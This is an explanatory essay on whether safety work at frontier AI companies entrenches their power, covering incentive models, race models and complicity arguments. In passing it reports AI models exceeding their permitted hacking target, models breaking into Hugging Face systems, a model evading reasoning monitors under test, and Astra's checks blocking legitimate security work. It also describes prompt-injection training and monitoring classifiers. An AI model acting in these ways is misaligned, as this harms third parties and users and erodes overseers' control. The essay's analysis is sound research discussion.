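# Does AI safety work entrench the power of the companies that do it? Commercial incentives at frontier AI developers

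## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three sell access to their models and employ people to do safety work, which means research, testing and safeguards meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. Some critics, many of whom take the dangers of AI seriously, think safety work at these companies benefits the companies more than the public. They argue that safer models are easier to sell, that the sales make a handful of firms rich and influential, and that the safety staff are partly to blame. Defenders answer that the work reduces harm, and that if careful people gave it up, they would leave the field to developers who care less.

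### A safeguard that is also a feature

OpenAI's research on the "instruction hierarchy" shows how one technique can support both views. A language model receives text from several sources. The company that provides the model writes a system message with general rules. A business that builds an application on the model adds a developer message, the user types a request, and tools such as search engines return text that may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The instruction hierarchy ranks these sources in that order, from highest to lowest. A model that respects it follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

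Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to keep to this ranking under attack. Each exercise paired an easy high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranked message designed to make the model break it. A second model wrote these messages, tested them on GPT-5-Mini during training and revised them. A short program checked whether each answer followed the rule, and the training rewarded those that did. Some exercises contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model could not earn its reward by refusing everything.

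The training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6 percent to 0.7 percent when the system message contained a safety policy. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the model followed the higher-ranked rule in 88.2 percent of cases, up from 63.8 percent. But many of the rules in the exercises had little to do with danger, such as answering in a format that other software can read, keeping a password secret, adding a disclaimer or not mentioning competitors. Businesses that offer chatbots to their customers want the model to follow such rules.

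But the new version did worse on some measures. On questions that resembled economically valuable uses of ChatGPT, its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a score for how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results on science and mathematics tests barely changed. A bank might therefore prefer the new version, while a casual user might slightly prefer the old one. Guo and colleagues measured behaviour, not sales, so we don't know how much a customer would pay for the difference.

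### The charge in four claims

Critics make four claims about cases like this one: safety work raises a model's commercial value, that value expands deployment and income, the income entrenches the developer's power, and the people who did the work share responsibility for the result. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept the early ones without accepting the later ones.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes the full argument. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further part in the company. Nielsen's example of safety work with commercial value is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Earlier chatbots often gave offensive replies. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press, and Nielsen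 credits it with a crucial role in the product's success and so in the investment race that followed. The dispute is over how much such a technique adds to a model's appeal, since people also buy models to write code or summarise contracts. If it adds only a little, it can't explain much of what follows.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either by selling access to it or by using it inside the company that made it. Internal use matters because leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by independent experts that the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies apply advances in making AI do what people want almost at once,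 both to ship products faster and to build better tools for their own programmers. The claim that safety work widens deployment fails if a company would have deployed just as widely without it. The claim is stronger if there is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act safer.

Safety work might instead hold a company back. Another forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, argues that testing uses up computing power, a failed test can force a company to retrain its model, and a cautious company may turn down a lucrative contract. Without regulation, only cautious companies accept these costs. Reckless ones pull ahead, attract the investment and use their stronger models to build even stronger ones. If that is right, safety research weakens the companies that take it most seriously, and power goes to others. The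 post concedes that the premise that caution slows a developer down is perhaps the weakest in its argument.

Entrenched power is influence over markets, rules or governments that rivals, voters and courts find hard to reverse. Large revenue alone isn't entrenched power, since a cheaper rival can take it away. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, calls companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "definitely vulnerable" for this reason. He thinks many views about AI safety are sincere, but also that commercial considerations matter a great deal when leading firms press for safety rules. Income might turn into entrenched power through such rules, or through society's dependence on a company's products. When people say that society could simply switch off a dangerous AI system, Nielsen asks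 whether it could switch off Facebook or X, now that so much of social life runs through them and powerful interests have grown up around them.

The last claim concerns complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. Theories differ over how much a contributor must know, intend or cause. Nielsen instead offers people in the field a rough test, which is to ask themselves whether their work adds to the power of the AI companies or strengthens the rest of society, above all its governance and defences. Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, but strongly hopes to be mistaken. Unlike a worry about corporate power, this belief depends on Nielsen's premise that any deep understanding of nature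 yields dangerous technologies along with useful ones, so that even perfectly obedient AI would speed the arrival of new weapons.

### Four types of safety work and their relation to sales

A safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls this an alignment tax and contrasts it with an "alignment windfall", a strategy that serves the public in the long run and also benefits the company in the short term. It argues that companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so discovering a new windfall makes it easier for them to adopt safer methods. On this view, the overlap between safety and profit that alarms Nielsen is the best available means of getting safety adopted. The size of the overlap depends on the type of work.

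Making models reliable and obedient comes closest to pure gain for the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, presents alignment as a reason to buy, because customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence". Its main evidence is a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI designed the test in light of a July incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Sol was tested without the safeguards that customers get, so the 48 percent overstates how often it would have done this for them. The improvement also matters for OpenAI's own work. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model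 drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Blocking misuse has a more mixed effect on sales. Public embarrassment is expensive, as Microsoft learned in 2016 when Twitter users taught its chatbot Tay to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) traces some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's later safety techniques partly to that failure. But a filter that stops criminals will also stop some paying customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including network defense. At launch the model refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate a software flaw and that defenders use to confirm the flaw is real. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards over the following weeks.

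A company measures dangerous abilities as part of its safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that these differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Measurement takes time and may oblige a company to restrict its own product, but it can also serve as advertising. Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the launch page lists its perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks alongside its scores for coding and office work. A buyer in the security business can take that score both as a warning and as a description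 of what the product can do.

Research on problems expected from future systems has the weakest link to present sales. One such problem is whether people will still be able to supervise an AI system by reading its written reasoning once the system can control what it writes there. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, but customers would hardly notice the difference. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the magazine Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that OpenAI used to have space for people whose research had no commercial application, and that staying insulated from commerce is now "probably somewhat different". Research on future systems can also become part of a product. OpenAI now runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions that automatically stop activity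 that looks unauthorised.

Nielsen's impression, which is not based on a count, is that nearly all technical alignment work at the frontier developers serves their business goals. If that is right, very little of it is work that only future systems will need.

### Why the incentives conflict

Safety staff at a frontier developer depend on the company for pay, promotion and computing power, but part of their job is to tell it to slow down, spend more or forgo a sale. Outsiders know little about how the companies divide their resources. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low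 but would not supply their own figures. Anthropic said safety is part of the work of all its main teams, which would make safety staff hard to count from job titles.

Safety researchers need the same chips that train stronger models and serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this competition mathematically. Its reference case gives 50 percent of computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. This split is a starting assumption, not direct evidence about any real company. The model does show that a chip earns nothing while it is used for safety research.

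Employees who own equity also gain when their company does. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings that could value them in the trillions of dollars. But owning equity doesn't determine an employee's views. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote publicly about being ready to give up Anthropic equity for a 1 percent higher chance of getting through the AI transition alive.

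AI safety is subject to what economists call a market failure. A company that sells a model collects the revenue, while much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim is harmed, but the product's price does not reflect that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 million dollars and prevents 50 million dollars of harm, of which only 5 million would have reached the company through lawsuits and lost customers. Installing it would leave society 40 million dollars better off and the company 5 million worse off, so the company has a financial reason to leave it out even if it means no harm.

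Courts could in principle make the company pay for the harm. Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and developers, application builders and users all contributed to it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that a company may profit from safety where customers or the fear of regulation demand it, but expects fierce competition to distort the calculation. The danger is a collective action problem in which every developer would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being a little less careful than the rest.

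Markets supply a lot of safety in some industries. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, which Nielsen attributes to costs that reach the airlines quickly and visibly. Markets do badly when harm arrives late, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. By that reasoning, customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, less reliably for one that cannot hurt strangers, and least for research into systems that do not yet exist.

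### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how much more widely a company would have to deploy a safer model before it caused more total harm than a riskier one. Finding out whether any company behaves that way requires observation. Moral argument addresses who is responsible, given the facts. It can show whether an excuse such as "someone worse would do it" is sound, but not how much a particular researcher's work contributed.

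Measurements of research can show whether a safety test tracks anything besides general ability, and which topics companies publish on. They leave out work that companies keep private, and according to Transformer, companies tightened limits on what staff may publish around 2022, when commercial competition set in. Market data are the most direct evidence of whether safety sells, but a single release changes many things at once. GPT-6 Astra launched with better coding, faster computer use and better alignment scores, so a jump in revenue afterward would not show which of these customers had paid for.

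A company's decisions are most informative when it has to choose between safety and money. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reports that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers had warned that its behaviour felt "off", and later said this was the wrong call. The public hears of only some of these choices, often from the companies themselves. Employees can supply some of the missing information, though those who speak out may not be typical.

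The claim that safety work entrenches companies' power rests largely on individual cases. A case can show that a safety measure gave a company leverage over a rival or a government, but it rarely shows whether the company would have had that leverage anyway. Governance designs, such as boards, trusts and outside auditors, establish who has the formal right to overrule a commercial decision. Observers can tell whether anyone will use that right only when using it would cost the company money.

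## Formal models of safety work, deployment and risk

The claim that safety work widens deployment depends largely on risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that applies the idea to AI, reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. Many studies in other fields found little or no effect. The post cautions that drivers take time to notice improvements in safety, so researchers who count accidents soon after a change may miss the response.

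An AI company might respond in the same way. The post suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models, because it made models more dependable. Whether the extra risk outweighs the improvement depends on how strongly the company responds.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real company. A single firm chooses how widely to deploy a model. If D is the amount of deployment, its profit is

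aD − bD²/2 − λxD.

The first two terms are earnings, which grow more and more slowly as D increases because the keenest customers buy first. The harm from each unit of deployment is x, and λ is the share of that harm the firm pays for, through lawsuits, lost customers or the price of liability insurance. In the earlier example, a safeguard prevented 50 million dollars of harm, of which the company would have paid 5 million, so λ was 0.1.

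The firm expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens at D = (a − λx)/b. Total harm is x times D. With a = 10, b = 1 and λ = 0.5, safety work that lowers x has these effects:

| Harm per unit (x) | Deployment (D) | Firm's profit | Total harm | Harm the firm does not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 16 |

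Cutting x from 16 to 10 makes each unit of deployment safer, but the firm deploys two and a half times as much, so total harm rises from 32 to 50. Cutting x further, to 4, brings total harm back down to 32. At that point, harm per unit is three quarters lower than at the start and the firm's profit is sixteen times higher, but total harm to the public is unchanged.

In this model, safety work always raises profit and deployment as long as the firm pays for some of the harm, but total harm can rise or fall. Total harm is largest when x equals a/2λ, which is 10 here. Above that level a small improvement in safety increases total harm, while below it every improvement reduces it. The first cut raises the firm's profit by 10.5 and leaves everyone else worse off by 9. The second raises the firm's profit by 19.5 and leaves everyone else better off by 9. Showing that safety work made a company richer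 and its product more widespread therefore doesn't show that it did harm.

Suppose λ rises to 0.8, so the firm pays for more of the harm. At x = 16 it now deploys nothing, because each unit would cost it 12.8 and earn at most 10. At x = 10 it deploys 2 units, which do 20 of harm, and at x = 4 it deploys 6.8 units, which do 27.2. Total harm and profit are both lower than before in every row of the table. But cutting x from 10 to 4, which used to lower total harm, now raises it, because safety work reduces the firm's liability per unit and so leads it to deploy more. A firm with λ = 0 deploys 10 units whatever the value of x, so safety work always lowers the harm it does, from 160 to 100 to 40. It still does more harm in every row than the firm that pays for 80 percent, so this result is not an argument for exempting companies from liability.

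### One developer and a catastrophe

In the example, harm adds up unit by unit. *Notes on risk compensation* instead models a single catastrophe that ends the world. Let C stand for how capable or widespread a company's AI is, and S for the amount of safety research that outsiders have done. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), which is 1 at C = 0, falls as C grows and rises with S. The company gets C + k if the world survives, where k is the value it places on a world without AI, and zero if it doesn't.

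The company's best choice is C = S − k, which gives a survival chance of e^(−1 + k/S). If k is zero, that chance is about 37 percent however much safety research anyone does, because the company raises capability in step with safety. If k is positive, which the post describes as the more typical case, safety research makes catastrophe more likely. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3 and lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 47 percent. When AI is very dangerous, a company that values the world as it is builds nothing until safety research makes building worth the risk. The post compares this with aviation, where there would be fewer crashes if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, because nobody would fly.

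These results assume that more capability is always worth more to the company, without limit. The post calls this assumption unrealistic. When a company already deploys nearly as much as it would if safety were no concern, it has little to gain by taking more risk. For example, once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made flying much safer, because flying recklessly would have saved passengers only a few minutes.

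A commenter on the post doubted that AI companies were showing any "meaningful restraint". If they are not holding back, safety work is simply good. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint yet but thought this had a good chance of changing. There are now cases of restraint, such as OpenAI's temporary limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity help. In that case, a better filter against criminals would plausibly lead to wider access. The post recommends that people choosing what to work on look for work that would greatly improve the safety of a system a company was about to release anyway, without doing the same for the stronger system it is holding back.

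### Races between developers

When developers compete, one that takes less risk may lose to one that takes more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success.

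Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team cuts s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the risk to 60 percent.

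In this model, safety research could reduce the score that a team gives up for each unit of safety. Halving it would have the same effect as doubling μ, and the risk with five teams would again fall from 80 to 60 percent. Risk compensation never outweighs the benefit here, because the model has only one kind of AI, so a team can't use better safety to build a more powerful and more dangerous one.

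The safety-performance tradeoff model of Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe drops that restriction. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) made it available as an interactive tool, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, built with a group called Modeling Cooperation. In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so that an AI model with the same performance is now safer. But each company can also trade the added safety for higher performance to beat its rivals, and in some cases this uses up the whole benefit.

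Safety research remains beneficial when companies are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be practical. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be there. According to Modeling Cooperation, safety research may therefore be most useful when developers are careless, while small improvements may encourage recklessness in developers who had been holding back. Safety can get worse overall, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the model uses one particular formula to pick the winner of the race. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Its analysis leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the performance boundary itself, which would let even careless companies offset some of the safety gain by increasing performance.

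People in a laboratory behave somewhat as race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers competed in a stylised race with safe and unsafe moves. Falling behind was associated with unsafe choices in an analysis that controlled for players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Unlike AI developers, though, the volunteers didn't answer to investors or regulators, or have colleagues who might resign.

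In two models from 2026, speed is the main danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

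Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race numerically. Three developers each give half their computing power to capability research. In 18 months they get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Requiring every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6 percent.

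Developers in this model go too fast for two reasons. Each considers only its own share of the danger it creates, like the firm that bears only a fraction of the harm it causes, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk if it is removed before the other cause, and 65 percent on average across both orders. In Gan's scenario, safety research helps, but the incentive to win the prize makes it much less effective than slowing down. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for any developer. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on its judgement.

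### The safety tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes defining the safety tax in terms of a model's internal representations. The definition assumes that the model represents safety and various abilities as directions in a mathematical space. The tax then depends on how much the safety direction overlaps with the ability directions, and is zero when they are at right angles.

In a race, the tax affects how much safety developers choose. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone. Performance grows with the computing power assigned to it, raised to the exponent β. Safety grows with its own computing power, raised to the exponent α, but shrinks as performance increases,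 at a rate set by θ. A high θ means a heavy tax. A negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier to achieve, similar to the alignment windfall described earlier.

If α and β are both 0.5 and a company quadruples its computing power for both performance and safety, its performance doubles. The odds that it avoids a disaster halve if θ is 2 and improve by about 41 percent if θ is 0.5. When θ is greater than α/β, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous, and raising the price makes it safer. A fall in chip prices can therefore help or hurt, depending on how quickly the difficulty of safety grows with capability, which nobody has measured well.

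Jensen and colleagues also looked at subsidies for one company. A large enough subsidy can push the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because a company that rivals can't catch is free to spend on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of disaster. Helping a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often reduces it. This gives limited support to the view that careful developers should stay ahead. The result also assumes that winning by a wider margin doesn't increase the prize.

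These results are awkward for anyone worried about entrenched power. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and in Jensen's model a race is safest when a single subsidised company has already won it. Neither model includes the harm a dominant company might do to the public. A reader who thinks that harm is large can accept the mathematics and still reject the remedy.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from research delays the next generation of models, which gives safety knowledge time to build up but also postpones better services. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if finishing the technology would improve their services a lot. In the baseline scenario, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cuts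 the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

### A model provider and the firms that build on it

Frontier developers sell much of their output to other businesses, which face the customers when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this arrangement with one model provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays the fine. The provider isn't liable in the main version of the model, but Tsoy finds that a version where it is liable behaves similarly.

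In one formal model, an AI provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training on its own data, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. This is a precise mechanism for the claim that safety sells, but it also means that the provider's financial interest in safety is limited by its ability to charge for it.

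The provider may underinvest in safety training because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, with its share depending on its bargaining power. Suppose firms pay a subscription, the provider gets half of any gain, and the benefit of its data to each firm grows with the square root of the amount of data. As long as the firms are adding training of their own, the provider then does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise everyone's joint profit. The firms would be better off paying it to do more, but each bargains separately and none wants to pay for an improvement that its competitors will also get.

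The firms themselves, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. If the provider does more safety training, however, each firm does correspondingly less. Until the provider's contribution exceeds what the firms would have wanted in total, its extra work saves the firms money but makes the final product no safer.

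In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the provider or for the firms never reduces safety, and fines for accidents raise it. Both policies cut profits, and a strict enough rule can drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but use public money. These results assume that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly.

Tsoy models common, limited errors that become rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. The main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. Tsoy assumes that the cost of imperfect safety is small compared with what firms earn, so making AI safer hardly changes how much they produce. This assumption rules out most risk compensation, so the model can't show whether a safer product would be used so much more that it does more harm overall.

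### Whether outside safety work replaces a company's own

Much safety research happens at universities and nonprofits, and its value depends on what companies would have done without it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than a dollar spent on capability. Under this assumption, an outsider who does safety work that a company wants for commercial reasons replaces work the company would have paid for. The company keeps the money and probably spends most of it on developing capabilities faster. The effect is small because safety budgets are small.

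In Tsoy's model, too, firms cut back their own safety work as the provider does more. But once the provider has done more than the firms would have done themselves, any further work adds to safety. And if each unit of safety training becomes cheaper, firms want more of it. By analogy, an outsider who only runs one more safety test for a company may change nothing, but inventing a cheaper method of testing may lead the company to test more.

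The post allows for other exceptions. People who care about the outcome may do better work than a company would otherwise have paid for, and may refuse to hide problems in ways that would produce deceptive AI. Some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. The argument also barely applies to research on preventing extinction that has little commercial use. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that highly theoretical work adds more than empirical work because others were unlikely to do it.

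The post also argues that concern about AI works like a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety effort and fewer failures, after which people relax. Safety work that prevents small failures may therefore leave the long-run level of effort unchanged. It may even be slightly harmful if a serious incident would have led to a treaty before AI systems became able to take over the world. According to the post, the July 2026 Hugging Face incident considerably raised the commercial incentive to invest in safety. The post therefore proposes not using some methods for controlling AI systems until the systems are dangerous enough to need them.

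This thermostat works badly even by the post's own description. It reacts late and unevenly, governments may do too little or too much, and small failures might have led to fixes that prevented the large one anyway. The failures that serve as warnings also harm people, and the post doesn't estimate how much harm a failure must do before a government responds well. Safety research can also produce warnings without an accident. The commenter who doubted that companies were restrained argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

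*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when a safety technique that sacrifices less usefulness leads a company to be safer. The answer depends on why the company gives up usefulness for safety. The company may be a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has, say, a dangerous competitor a year behind. Such a company adopts whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness lost, so better techniques help. Redwood adds that making this company more capable would lead it to give up more usefulness for safety, because extra speed is worth less to a company that is already fast. That is a reason to welcome a careful company's commercial success, though Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors.

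Alternatively, the company cares much less about the risk but makes concessions to people it needs, such as employees who might quit. If those people can choose which concessions to ask for, less burdensome techniques again lead to more safety. This no longer holds when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then does whatever satisfies them with the least burden to itself, which may be safety theatre. Redwood therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check even if the company isn't sincere.

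Even if all this is right, risk compensation could still occur. A better technique makes a company safer only if the company keeps giving up nearly as much usefulness as before. If the company uses the improvement to give up less, some or all of the safety gain disappears. Redwood's post doesn't estimate how often companies do this. Separately, if the reasonable developer really shares the advocate's judgement, it already spends the right amount on safety, and pressing it to spend more would be a mistake.

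### Competition, liability and what rivals can see

Competition makes developers less careful in most of these models, but it doesn't by itself make safety research backfire. The research backfires when a developer had been holding back because of the risk and can trade the added safety for more capability or wider deployment. Liability therefore has a mixed effect. It lowers total harm in the worked example, but it also makes developers more cautious, and safety work then reduces that caution.

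Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about competition. Two profit-maximising firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold rises at a steady pace that neither controls. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high, and in between either outcome can last. Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that stay level with the threshold can then grow quickly without danger. But even safety progress nearly as fast as the firms' top speed doesn't rule out a race.

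Greater danger above the threshold also favours pacing. Safety work can therefore push the firms in either direction. Research that raises the threshold encourages pacing, while a safeguard that only reduces the danger of crossing it encourages racing. The model can't show which kind of work companies do more of, and it assumes that safety progress takes no resources.

The models differ on whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding makes restraint harder, because a firm that keeps new capabilities secret until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. In one case with two teams and maximum enmity, letting every team see everyone's ability raises the risk from 50 percent under ignorance to two thirds. Their teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close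 can only respond by choosing a lower one. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model keep adjusting, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. The later model is the better guide on this point because AI companies also make such decisions repeatedly. Their strongest systems are also often internal ones that rivals can't see.

Nobody has fitted any of these models to real firms. Jensen and colleagues chose values for their equations and solved them by computer, and Tsoy picked mathematical forms that are standard in economics or match how AI errors shrink with more data. Applying even the simple example at the start of this section would require knowing how much harm a model does per unit of use, what share of that harm the company pays for, and how much more widely the company deployed the model after a safeguard improved. A company could look up only the last of these in its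 own records.

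## Arguments that safety staff are complicit, and the replies

Critics of safety work at frontier developers often don't distinguish between the claims that the work has bad effects, that the researcher is to blame and that the researcher should leave. If a piece of safety work led a company to deploy a model more widely and cause more harm, the researcher wouldn't necessarily be to blame, since they may have had no way of knowing. Even a researcher who shares the blame for past harm may prevent more harm by staying than by resigning.

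A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A researcher builds a filter that stops a new model from helping people make biological weapons. Under the company's safety framework, the model can't go on sale without one. The managers know that the model is also very good at running scams, but they release it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Later they spend some of the revenue on misleading lobbying for a licensing rule that would shut out smaller competitors.

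Complicity requires a wrong, and this case involves two, the reckless release and the misleading lobbying. If the company had only sold a good model and grown rich, the researcher would have been complicit in nothing. Anyone who accuses safety staff of complicity in a company's power therefore has to show that the company gained that power wrongly or misused it.

### Tests of complicity

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, author of *Complicity*, argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. They have what he calls a participatory intention, like friends planning a picnic who buy wine and cheese for the sake of the picnic. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the bombing of Dresden. On this view, those who took part owe regret and self-scrutiny, even if none of them individually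 changed the number of deaths.

Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses two of Kutz's cases that resemble the safety researcher's. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. The engineer may dislike this but is still complicit, because he or she keeps working with the company. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that its funder, the US Defense Department, will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the funder's project.

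By this test, the researcher shares responsibility for the reckless release, because the filter was a deliberate contribution to the launch. "I only built the filter" is Miriam's defence. The lobbying is harder to judge because the researcher never meant to help with it, though the engineer never meant to help make land mines either. Much depends on whether the researcher had reason to expect the lobbying and kept working anyway.

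Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people are good enough at deceiving themselves to feel no tension. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation that defines it. At an AI company, the answer depends on the terms of the job. A researcher who can stop a launch can coherently claim to work for safety, but the claim is much weaker if the job consists of getting launches approved.

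Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that a person must make a difference to be complicit. Accomplices make their difference through what the main wrongdoer does. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. The filter clearly contributed to the release, since the company couldn't have launched without it, but it contributed only a share of the money for the lobbying. In Gardner's view, a person who contributes to a wrong has something to justify, and at least some questions of justification must be settled before deciding whether that person is complicit. The researcher built the filter to prevent attacks with biological weapons. If that was a good enough reason, the researcher may not be an accomplice.

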